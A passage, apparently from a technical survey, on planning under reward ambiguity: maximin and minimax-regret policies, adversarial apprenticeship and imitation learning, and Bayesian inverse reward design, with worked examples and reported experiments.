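The planner also needs a separation oracle for the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve. Huang and colleagues rely on the classic theorem in combinatorial optimization that an efficient way to maximize any linear function over a polytope also gives an efficient way to separate points from it. The solver can do this maximization, because maximizing w·μ over achievable feature expectations μ is the same as solving the Markov decision process with reward weights w.

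With both oracles, the ellipsoid method can solve the linear program without listing all its constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every possible solution and tests the centre. If an oracle rejects the centre, the inequality it returns cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the remaining part in a smaller ellipsoid. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid's volume is too small to contain a better solution.

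The result is a vector of feature expectations, μ\*, not a policy. The second oracle must have called the solver many times before accepting μ\*, and μ\* is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies those calls returned. A small linear program finds the weights. The agent picks one of those policies at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout.

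This settles the theoretical question, but the method is slow, because each test of a point runs one ellipsoid method inside another. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, based on a technique from online learning called follow the perturbed leader. The agent and the adversary take turns for T rounds:

- The agent adds up all the weights that the adversary has chosen so far, adds some random noise, and uses the solver to find the best policy for the total.
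- The adversary adds up the feature expectations of the agent's policies so far, adds some random noise, and finds the consistent weights that give the lowest total return.

At the end, the agent picks one of its T policies at random. The noise keeps its choices from being completely predictable, which an opponent could exploit. Many similar techniques, including the multiplicative weights used in some imitation algorithms, keep a separate number for every option. That is infeasible here because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

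The proof takes only a few steps. With high probability, neither side does worse over the T rounds than its best fixed choice in hindsight by more than some amount B, which grows like √T. So the agent's policies together earn, under the worst fixed weights, at least their actual total minus B. That actual total is at least what the best single policy would have earned against the adversary's choices, minus another B. And the average of the adversary's choices is itself a consistent reward, because the set is convex, so the best policy against it earns at least the maximin value. The random mixture therefore falls short of the maximin value by at most 2B/T, which works out as

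k² (6 + 4√(ln 1/ξ)) / √T

with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. To halve the error, one needs four times as many rounds.

The constants in the formula are large. For a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, Huang and colleagues report that the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. For that run, at 90% confidence, the formula allows an error of about 450, while reaching the goal is worth only 10. Even with five features, getting the proven error down to 0.1 would take about ten million rounds. The algorithm evidently does much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but a planner who stops after a few hundred rounds has no useful guarantee. Computing the finished policy's lowest return over R is a much better test than relying on the formula.

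The method also tolerates an imperfect solver. If the solver may miss the best policy by up to η, the oracle can accept weights that are not consistent. It might even accept two sets of weights and reject their midpoint, so the accepted weights need not form a convex set. Huang and colleagues show that any weights it accepts are consistent for a shortfall of ε + η, and become consistent for ε when multiplied by ε/(ε + η). This rescaling works because shrinking a reward shrinks every shortfall, the same property that made ε harder to choose. It requires ε above zero and a known η.

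### Experiments with unfamiliar features

The grid experiments tested how the agent handles terrain the demonstrator never encountered. The demonstrator crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, with penalties of, for example, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 per square, to reach a goal worth 10. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid in which a fifth of the squares were a new type. The discount factor was 0.95 and the demonstrator's allowed shortfall was 0.5. A baseline agent used the true penalties for the four familiar types and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for the new one.

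Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the new terrain, and its use of the other four types was close to the demonstrator's. The baseline agent often crossed the new terrain when the terrain's random penalty was low. In a second version, each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The maximin agent then also kept away from squares next to the new terrain, and entered it only occasionally, by accident.

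The agent's behavior is unsurprising, since the worst consistent reward makes unfamiliar terrain as bad as the bounds allow, and a detour loses little return when four fifths of the squares are familiar. Huang and colleagues also used only maps on which the goal was worth reaching under every consistent reward. The experiment confirms that the algorithm finds the intended policy and can carry a demonstrator's preferences into a much larger environment. It doesn't measure how much return the agent gives up by being cautious when the new terrain is harmless.

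The cart-pole experiment gives some idea of how much reward a worst-case policy can give up. In the experts' own environments, each step at the blue block gave a reward of −2 and each step at the yellow block gave +2, on top of +1 for every step that the pole stayed up. The first expert avoided the blue block and earned more than 450 per episode. The second earned more than 1,000, most of it from the yellow block. The agent that learned only from the first expert stayed away from both blocks, and so gave up most of the reward it could have earned.

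Cart-pole has continuous positions and speeds, so Huang and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error and may not find the best policy. Its error η is also unknown, so the theory for imperfect solvers doesn't strictly cover this experiment. They present the result as evidence that the method works on harder tasks. The policy's behaviour in 2,000 test episodes looks suitably careful, but those episodes don't verify its worst case.

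### Double oracles

Follow the perturbed leader gives every earlier round equal weight. The double-oracle algorithm of McMahan and colleagues instead keeps a short list of policies and a short list of rewards, and solves the small game between them exactly. It then finds the best of all policies against the adversary's current mixture of rewards, and the reward in R that is worst for the agent's current mixture of policies. It adds each to its list and solves the slightly larger game.

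Each answer also gives a limit on the true robust value. The best return under any one consistent reward is an upper limit, since no policy can guarantee more. The worst return of any one policy under the consistent rewards is a lower limit. The planner can stop when the two limits are close enough, and it then knows how far from optimal the current policy could be.

In the two-route example, suppose the lists start with the top route and w1. The best policy under w1 earns 100, and the top route earns 70 under its worst reward, w2, so the value lies between 70 and 100. The algorithm adds w2 to the reward list, and the adversary uses it. The best policy against w2 is the bottom route, which earns 90, so the upper limit falls to 90. The algorithm then adds the bottom route to the policy list. The bottom route's worst return is also 90, so the lower limit rises to 90 and the algorithm stops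 with that route.

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on maps for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors. They divided a university building into grid squares and compared the algorithm with a commercial solver run on the full linear program.

| Grid | Possible sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
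| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

The ratio of nearly 500 in the third row is partly due to 2003 hardware, on which the commercial solver ran short of memory. The smaller problems give a fairer comparison, and there the double-oracle method was still 12 to 30 times as fast. It is faster because finding a route under fixed costs is a shortest-path problem, which special algorithms solve very quickly, and because most routes, such as those that go in circles, never join the list.

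The method is not always this fast. If the lists grow to include every policy and every reward, it takes longer than solving the whole problem at once, and some games require exponentially many rounds. The simple proof that it stops also requires a finite list of rewards, or at least of corners of R. Still, the method can use existing planning software specialized for a task. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) applies it to a security patrol and several standard planning problems, using an off-the-shelf planner that does not model adversaries.

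### Why minimax regret is harder

If R is a list of candidate rewards, minimax regret is also a linear program. The planner first solves K ordinary planning problems to find V_i, the best return under each r_i, and then solves

minimize δ subject to V_i − d·r_i ≤ δ for i = 1, …, K, the flow constraints and d ≥ 0

The difficulty begins when R is a polytope described by inequalities. For maximin, the adversary minimizes d·r, which is linear in r. For regret, the adversary chooses a reward r and also the rival policy that does best under it, with frequencies g, to maximize

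g·r − d·r

The first term multiplies two unknowns. As a function of r alone, the best return is the highest of many linear functions, so it is convex. Minimizing a convex function is easy, but the adversary is maximizing this one, and its maximum lies at a corner of R. A search that moves from corner to corner can get stuck at one that is better than all its neighbours but worse than a distant corner. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

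Regan and Boutilier solve the problem exactly by constraint generation. A master program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of rewards, each stored with the highest return any policy can achieve under it. A subproblem then finds the reward in R that maximizes this policy's regret. If that regret is no larger than the policy's maximum regret over the list, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new reward to the list and repeats both steps.

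The master program is linear and solves quickly. The subproblem is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, indicating whether the rival policy takes that action. Ten states and five actions require 50 such variables, and solution time grows fast enough that Regan and Boutilier consider the exact method feasible only for small problems. The gap between the two programs' values shrinks quickly in the early rounds. A planner who stops early knows the current policy's largest regret and the most that further rounds could reduce it.

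They also try a shortcut that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. On random problems, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. On a problem with 90 states and ten actions, each computation took less than three seconds. Because the shortcut can miss the worst reward, it can understate the regret but never overstate it. That is fine for their purpose, deciding what to ask the user next. But a safety guarantee can't rely on a regret that may be understated, so a planner who needs one should run the exact subproblem at least once on the final policy.

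*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) breaks regret into contributions from single steps and applies dynamic programming to them. This lets the adversary change the model from step to step, so when the uncertainties in different states depend on each other, the method gives an upper bound on the true regret. Planning several steps at a time, with the adversary held to one choice during each stretch, tightens the bound but takes more computation.

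Exact methods have improved since. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a finite list of models that may differ in both rewards and transitions, and look for a policy that doesn't randomize. They prove that even this is NP-hard, because any 3-SAT logic puzzle can be turned into a list of models for which a policy with zero regret exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Their algorithm, KAPS, fixes the actions in a few states at a time and discards any partial policy whose regret is already certain to exceed the best found so far. Compared with earlier methods, it found policies of similar quality and proved them optimal much more often.

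KAPS can also prepare several policies at once, for when someone will learn the true model just before the agent starts. For example, a rescue team might rehearse two plans and choose between them after inspecting the site. In every benchmark that Lutz and colleagues tried, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero.

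## Imitation algorithms that play against an adversarial reward

Minimax regret is hard to compute because the adversary chooses a rival policy along with the reward. The problem becomes easy again if the planner fixes the rival in advance, and several well-known imitation methods choose the demonstrator as the rival. They solve

max over π of min over w in W of w·(μ_π − μ_E)

where μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations and W is a broad class of reward weights. This is the baseline criterion with W in place of the consistent set R. The planner keeps even the rewards under which the demonstrator does badly, so the method doesn't need a demonstrator who is nearly optimal. The demonstrations enter only through μ_E, which has one number per feature.

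### What the game guarantees

Let v\* be the value of this game, which can't be negative because the agent could copy the demonstrator. A policy that achieves v\* satisfies

w·μ_π ≥ w·μ_E + v\* for every w in W

The agent therefore does at least as well as the demonstrator if the true reward is anywhere in W. The guarantee weakens slightly when the planner has to estimate μ_E from recordings. It weakens by at most 2η if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and every entry of the estimate is within η of the true value.

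Whether the agent can do better than the demonstrator depends on W. Suppose the planner doesn't know which features are good or bad, so W contains −w whenever it contains w. A gain under w is then a loss under −w, so the agent can do no better than match the demonstrator on every feature. If W contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, the agent's worst case is −‖μ_π − μ_E‖, so it brings μ_π as close to μ_E as possible.

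Now suppose the planner knows the sign of each feature's weight and defines every feature so that more of it is better. W then contains the non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the adversary puts all the weight on the feature where the agent gains least. Say a driver scores 3 for speed and 3 for keeping clear of other cars, a fast policy scores 9 and 3, and a careful policy scores 1 and 7. Tossing a fair coin between the two policies gives expected scores of 5 and 5, which beats the driver by 2 under every reward in W. If the planner didn't know whether speed was good or bad, the same coin toss could do worse than the driver by 2.

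By the minimax theorem, v\* is also the demonstrator's smallest shortfall from the best policy across all rewards in W. It is therefore the smallest ε for which at least one reward in W is consistent with the demonstration. If these are the only policies available, the driver falls short by at least 2 under every reward, so a planner who assumed ε = 1 would find no reward consistent with the demonstration.

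### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng allowed weights of either sign. Their algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most a tolerance τ, stop. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

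When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within τ of μ_E, and the agent uses this mixture. With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. A simpler version skips the search in step 2 and sets the weights to μ_E minus the feature expectations of the current mixture. These weights reward the agent for whatever it does less of than the demonstrator.

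The algorithm is not designed to identify the true reward. If μ_π is within τ of μ_E, the two returns differ by at most τ under any weights of length at most 1, so the planner does not need to resolve the ambiguity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches feature matching as the answer to reward ambiguity.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulated car on a busy highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the agent learned to imitate all five. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the agent's collision feature averaged 0.133, slightly higher than the demonstrator's 0.117.

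### Multiplicative weights

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that feature matching makes the agent do almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. They described the problem explicitly as a game, and assumed that the planner knows the sign of each weight. Their algorithm runs for T rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
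2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^G(i), where G(i) = [(1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2]/4, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Return to step 2.
4. After T rounds, pick one of the T policies at random and follow it.

The number β is 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), slightly below 1. Features on which the agent falls behind the demonstrator gain weight relative to those on which it does better, so they count for more when the algorithm chooses the next policy.

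We can work through the example of the driver with scores of 3 and 3, using β = 0.9 and the raw gain μ(i) − μ_E(i) as the exponent to keep the arithmetic short. With equal weights, the fast policy earns 6 and the careful one 4, so the agent drives fast. It scores 6 more than the driver on speed and the same on clearance, so the weight on speed falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The fast policy is still slightly better, so the agent uses it again and the weight falls to 0.22. The careful policy is now better, and the agent switches to it. This policy loses 2 on speed and gains 4 on clearance, which returns the weight on speed to 0.35. After that, the two policies alternate, and their average approaches the fair coin toss that beats the driver by 2.

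Syed and Schapire proved that the final mixture earns at least w·μ_E + v\* − τ under the true weights, with high probability, given enough recordings. If the solver is exact and the features describe the reward perfectly, the number of rounds needed is

T ≥ 81 ln k / [2 τ² (1 − γ)²]

For ten features, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this is about 9,300 rounds. Using a hundred features would only double that number, but it would multiply Abbeel and Ng's bound by about 20, because their bound grows roughly like k ln k.

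Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in another driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent matching its features | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
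| Agent using multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent matching its features | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent using multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the bad demonstrator, the agent improved on all three features, as the guarantee with a positive v\* would suggest. No policy can beat the fast demonstrator on speed, so the adversary can put all the weight on speed and v\* is zero. The agent still had fewer than half as many collisions as this demonstrator, but the worst-case criterion doesn't explain the improvement, because copying the demonstrator would have had the same worst case.

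The algorithm can also run without a demonstrator if the planner sets μ_E to zero. The algorithm then maximizes the worst-case return over W. In the simulator, the resulting agent drove at medium speed, as fast as it could without risking a collision.

### A single linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with one computation. Only the k features matter as candidate rewards, because every reward in W is a mixture of them. The planner solves

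maximize B subject to B ≤ Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) φ_i(s, a) − μ_E(i) for i = 1, …, k

together with the flow constraints on d and d ≥ 0. This is the linear program of the previous section with the demonstrator's score subtracted from each feature's total. It gives a stationary policy directly. (The same paper shows how to turn the output of the older algorithms into a stationary policy, by averaging the occupancy frequencies of the policies in the mixture.)

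The linear program was much faster. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's, while the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 1,128 seconds.

But the linear program's policies were sometimes worse than those from multiplicative weights. Syed and colleagues tested three drivers, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the drivers and the agents that imitated them under 10,000 random weightings of the features. The fast driver averaged 8.25, the agent from the linear program 8.84 and the agent from multiplicative weights 9.83. The ordering was the same for the other two drivers.

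Syed and colleagues describe this as poor tie-breaking. When the demonstrator is already optimal on one feature, v\* is zero, and a linear program can return any of the many policies that achieve it. Multiplicative weights never reduce a feature's weight to exactly zero, so each policy the algorithm finds is optimal for a reward that gives every feature positive weight. This probably explains the algorithm's advantage. A planner could get a similar effect by solving a second linear program that maximizes the average gain while keeping the worst case at v\*.

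### Guarding against bad predictions

Many different policies can match the same feature expectations, and matching alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the policy whose actions are most random, given only what the agent has seen so far. For a task with a fixed number of steps, this policy has the form

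π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

where the planner adjusts the weights θ until the policy's feature expectations equal μ_E. This is the random-mistake model that an earlier section used to narrow down the reward, with λ = 1. Ziebart and colleagues justify it without claiming that people really make mistakes in this way.

Their justification is a worst case over behaviour instead of over rewards. Suppose someone has to predict the demonstrator's actions knowing only μ_E. They assign a probability to each action and lose −log p when the demonstrator takes an action to which they gave probability p. The demonstrator's true policy π̃ could be any member of M, the set of all policies with feature expectations μ_E. The predictor solves

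min over π of max over π̃ in M of E_π̃[ −Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

and the maximum causal entropy policy is the solution.

To prove this, we substitute the formulas above into the loss and add up the steps. The V terms for intermediate states cancel, leaving an expected loss of E[V(s₀)] − θ·μ_E. This depends on the true behaviour only through μ_E, so it is the same for every member of M. No other prediction has a better worst case, because the demonstrator might follow the maximum causal entropy policy, and then no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

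For example, suppose we know only that a commuter takes the left of three roads half the time. The maximum entropy prediction is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and its expected loss is 1.04 however the commuter divides the remaining trips between the other two roads. A prediction of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would have an expected loss of 1.50 if the commuter took the third road on all the remaining trips.

This guarantee is about prediction and gives no extra protection to an agent that acts. The policy matches μ_E, so under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, it earns what the demonstrator earned, even if the demonstrator did badly. Matching μ_E is useful when the demonstrations are noisy. Ziebart and colleagues generated five deliberately imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. A competing method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, did poorly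 because no such reward existed. Maximum causal entropy found a reward under which the best controller hovered better than the demonstrations.

### A neural network as the adversary

The methods so far depend on someone choosing good features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the adversary choose any reward function at all and charge a penalty ψ(r) for the choice. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the game is

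max over π of min over r of [ r·(d_π − d_E) + ψ(r) ] + λH(π)

where d_E is again the demonstrator's occupancy frequencies and H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The earlier methods are special cases without the entropy term, in which the penalty is zero for rewards in W and infinite for all others. With no penalty anywhere, the agent has to match d_E exactly. That is a bad idea with a finite set of recordings, because the agent could then never do anything that the recordings happen to leave out.

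Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that permits flexible rewards without demanding an exact match. Theirs applies to positive rewards and is the average, over the demonstrator's state-action pairs, of

r − log(1 − e^(−r))

This grows without limit as r approaches zero, so the adversary pays heavily for giving the demonstrator's own actions a low reward. Now write D(s, a) for e^(−r(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1. The bracket in the game becomes

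−[ Σ d_π log D + Σ d_E log(1 − D) ]

This is the standard loss of a classifier that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the agent rather than the demonstrator. The adversary's search for the worst reward is therefore the same as training a classifier to tell the two apart, which neural networks do well.

For given policies, the best classifier outputs D = d_π/(d_π + d_E). If the agent takes an action three times as often as the demonstrator, D is ¾ and the reward is −log ¾, or about 0.29. If it takes an action a third as often, D is ¼ and the reward is about 1.39. The reward is highest for actions that the demonstrator takes much more often than the agent currently does.

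The algorithm alternates between the two players. It runs the current policy to collect trajectories, improves the classifier slightly, and then improves the policy slightly under the new reward. It doesn't need a table of transition probabilities. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, making a human figure walk, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while directly copying the demonstrator's actions never got above 60%. Agents trained against Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards, or Syed and Schapire's, did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Ho and Ermon say this happened because these classes are too narrow unless someone designs the features very carefully.

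The neural adversary also has drawbacks. The agent needed about as much practice as learning from the true reward would have taken. The adversary can also reward or punish any behaviour, so the agent does best by becoming indistinguishable from the demonstrator and can no longer hope to outperform it, as it could with known signs.

### Copied faults and changed environments

The agent that learned to crash into cars was working as intended. If the planner has no information about whether collisions are good or bad, W includes a reward that favours them, and an agent that avoided collisions would do worse than the demonstrator under that reward. Correcting a demonstrator's faults requires information from outside the demonstrations.

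Besides known signs, prior information about the reward can include a rough guess r̂ at the whole function. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) uses such a guess and penalizes the adversary by ψ(r) = α‖r − r̂‖² for choosing the reward r. Setting α = 0 recovers ordinary apprenticeship learning. The larger α is, the more weight the planner gives the guess relative to the demonstrator.

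In a one-step example of this trade-off, the demonstrator always takes the first of two actions, and the guessed reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. For α up to 1, the adversary settles on a reward of ½ for both actions, and the agent copies the demonstrator with probability 1 − α. For α above 1, the agent always takes the second action, which corrects the demonstrator's mistake if the guess is right but introduces a mistake if the demonstrator's choice was better.

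A change of environment is a harder problem for these methods. The proof that v\* is at least zero depends on the agent being able to get μ_E by copying the demonstrator. In a different environment, the same policy may produce different totals. The planner could solve the game again with the old μ_E, but the value might be negative, and the old totals may also be the wrong target. Suppose a driver spends three minutes of each trip on a motorway because the town has only a short one. In a town with a longer motorway, an agent that matches this figure will turn off after three minutes, even if the driver would have stayed on.

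Reusing the adversary's reward doesn't help either. If the agent in Ho and Ermon's game succeeds completely, the discriminator D outputs ½ everywhere, so the final reward is constant and doesn't distinguish between policies. Abbeel and Ng likewise give no guarantee about the reward weights their algorithm finds.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. The reward weights this assumption rules out in the old environment stay ruled out in the new one. The games in this section don't rely on that assumption, so they have no comparable constraint on the weights to carry over. These games suit a planner who doubts the demonstrator's skill but will act in the same environment.

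### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory mostly concerns how much data these games need. For general classes of rewards and policies, earlier guarantees required both demonstrations and practice episodes in proportion to 1/τ², where τ is the error, so ten times the accuracy took a hundred times the data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that on the order of 1/τ demonstrations can be enough when the demonstrator and the environment are both deterministic.

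Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reach 1/τ for both kinds of data even when the demonstrator acts randomly. They penalize the adversary for the average squared size of its rewards and the agent for departing from a reference policy. These penalties make both players' problems strongly curved, so estimation errors do less damage. However, the guarantee applies to the penalized game, so it doesn't directly bound how far the agent's return falls below the demonstrator's.

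Zhou and colleagues also list a result for deterministic demonstrators, where directly copying the actions needs only about 1/τ demonstrations and no interaction with the environment. This weakens the case for playing the game at all. They accept that interaction isn't always necessary and present their own result as a measure of how efficient the reward-based alternative can be.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. Ho and Ermon suggested starting the agent from a policy that copies the demonstrator. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also uses the copied policy to initialize the adversary's reward. Under the random-mistake model, log π_E(a | s) differs from the true reward only by terms that don't affect which policy is best, so the copied policy's log-probabilities can serve as the first reward.

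*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the same game to language models. It uses examples of expert answers to train a model to reason when no program can check whether an answer is right. One model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes an answer, and the critic compares it with the expert's and tries to identify which is the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly.

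An early version, in which the critic judged one answer at a time, was unstable. As the policy improved, the critic could only guess, so the reward it gave the policy became noisy and uninformative. Cai and colleagues fixed this by showing the critic both answers and letting it declare a tie. They also keep training the critic on all past answers. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that this matters in such games because a classifier trained only against its opponent's current strategy can cycle through the same strategies and lose every time.

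Accuracy rose by 13.7% on an arithmetic puzzle and by 8.2% on a broad set of mathematics problems, compared with the best other methods without a checker. On poetry, the trained model's win rate against the experts' poems, as decided by a judging model, rose by 19.1%. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists related work that uses adversarial training to copy a proprietary model's abilities and to prove theorems.

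These gains are relative to other ways of learning from the same examples. The old limit still applies because the critic is rewarded for recognizing the expert's answer, so it can rank that answer above a noticeably better one.

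## Using probabilities to soften the worst case

A maximin planner treats every reward in the consistent set alike, however unlikely. In the two-route example with ε = 25, w2 alone determines the choice, even if the odds against it are a thousand to one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a set, so the planner can choose how much weight to give the unlikely ones.

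### From demonstrations to a posterior

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a prior, a distribution over rewards that expresses what the planner believes before seeing any data. They then treated each action of the demonstrator as evidence. Write Q\*(s, a, r) for the best return available under r after taking action a in state s. The demonstrator is assumed to choose a with probability

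Pr(a | s, r) = exp(β Q\*(s, a, r)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β Q\*(s, a′, r))

where β measures skill. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at a large β they are almost always the best ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability that it gives to the observed actions, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

In the two-route example, suppose β is 0.079. A demonstrator whose goal is w1 then takes the top route 69% of the time, and one whose goal is w2 takes it 17% of the time. Seeing the top route once multiplies the odds of w1 over w2 by four. If the two were equally likely beforehand, w1 now has probability 0.8. A second such demonstration raises the odds to 16 to 1, and a third to 64 to 1. The consistent set for ε = 25 would stay the same after any number of these demonstrations.

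The extra information comes from extra assumptions, including the value of β and the independence of each choice. Doubling β would lower the probability of w2 after one demonstration from 0.2 to about 0.05. If the demonstrator takes the top route out of habit, the choices aren't independent, and the calculation would overstate the evidence from repeated demonstrations.

The result also depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most rewards are probably close to zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range for tasks with a few goals. They also show that Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and its whole policy is known.

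The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so planners draw samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, does this on a fine grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a random neighbour of the current reward and moves there if the neighbour is more probable. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. In the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Computing Q\* for every neighbour would mean solving a planning problem at each step, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when another policy is better under the neighbour.

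They prove that the algorithm converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. They consider this condition harmless because the planner can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards imply a demonstrator who chooses almost at random, so the posterior differs from the one the planner wanted.

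The result is a list of sampled rewards r₁, …, r_N, each with probability 1/N. The simplest way to use the list is to choose the policy that is optimal for the average reward, which maximizes expected return. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy also minimizes expected regret.

However, averaging discards the uncertainty. If half the samples give lava a reward of +1 and the other half −1, the average is zero, and the agent will drive through lava whenever that route is shorter.

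### A designer's draft as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written down. In their method, inverse reward design, the draft is only evidence about what the designer wants, and it is informative only about the environment the designer had in mind. Let w̃ be the draft's weights and μ̃ the feature expectations of an agent that optimizes them in the training environment. They assume that

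Pr(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

so designers tend to write drafts that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true weights w. If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of μ̃ is zero whatever the draft. The draft's weight on lava is then uninformative, and the posterior keeps rewards that penalize lava heavily.

Computing the exact posterior requires summing over every draft the designer might have written and solving a planning problem for each. One shortcut is to pretend the agent has seen β demonstrations with feature totals μ̃ and apply maximum-entropy IRL to them.

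"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's draft reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A regression on 1,000 examples of these three terrains converted it into a reward based on the 50 numbers.

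A robot that optimized this reward literally often drove into lava, because the regression gave lava squares arbitrary values. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously avoided the lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as the target.

For the cautious planning, the robot drew samples w_i from the posterior and chose a path against the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions. One finds the worst sample for the path as a whole, and the other finds the worst sample separately at each step:

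max over paths of min over i of Σ_t w_i·φ(s_t)

max over paths of Σ_t min over i of w_i·φ(s_t)

The step-by-step version gives the adversary the same excessive freedom as a rectangular set, yet it avoided lava more reliably. They suspect that its extra caution made up for a poor approximation of the posterior, which came from a limited number of samples. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each sample makes each of them bad with probability ¼, independently. Among 100 samples, at least one almost certainly makes any given terrain bad, but there is only a 9% chance that one makes all five bad at once. The whole-path version needs that one sample to treat all five as bad, while the step-by-step version can combine several.

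A worst case over samples has the same problem of the arbitrary zero as maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference value from the return under each sample, and tried three:

- The value of the starting state, so that a very uncertain agent prefers to stay where it is.
- The value of the training totals μ̃, which makes the problem a baseline criterion with the designer's intended training behaviour as the benchmark.
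- The logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all paths. This is a smoothed version of the best possible return, so the criterion resembles minimax regret.

The training totals worked best. The researchers think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path much like one from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The method avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also steer around a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the samples, which leads to the same problem.

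The worst sample also depends on how many samples the planner draws. A reward with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples, but will almost always appear among a thousand. The agent would become more cautious just because the sampler ran for longer.

### Percentile criteria

A planner can avoid this by fixing in advance how much probability to ignore. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria of the form

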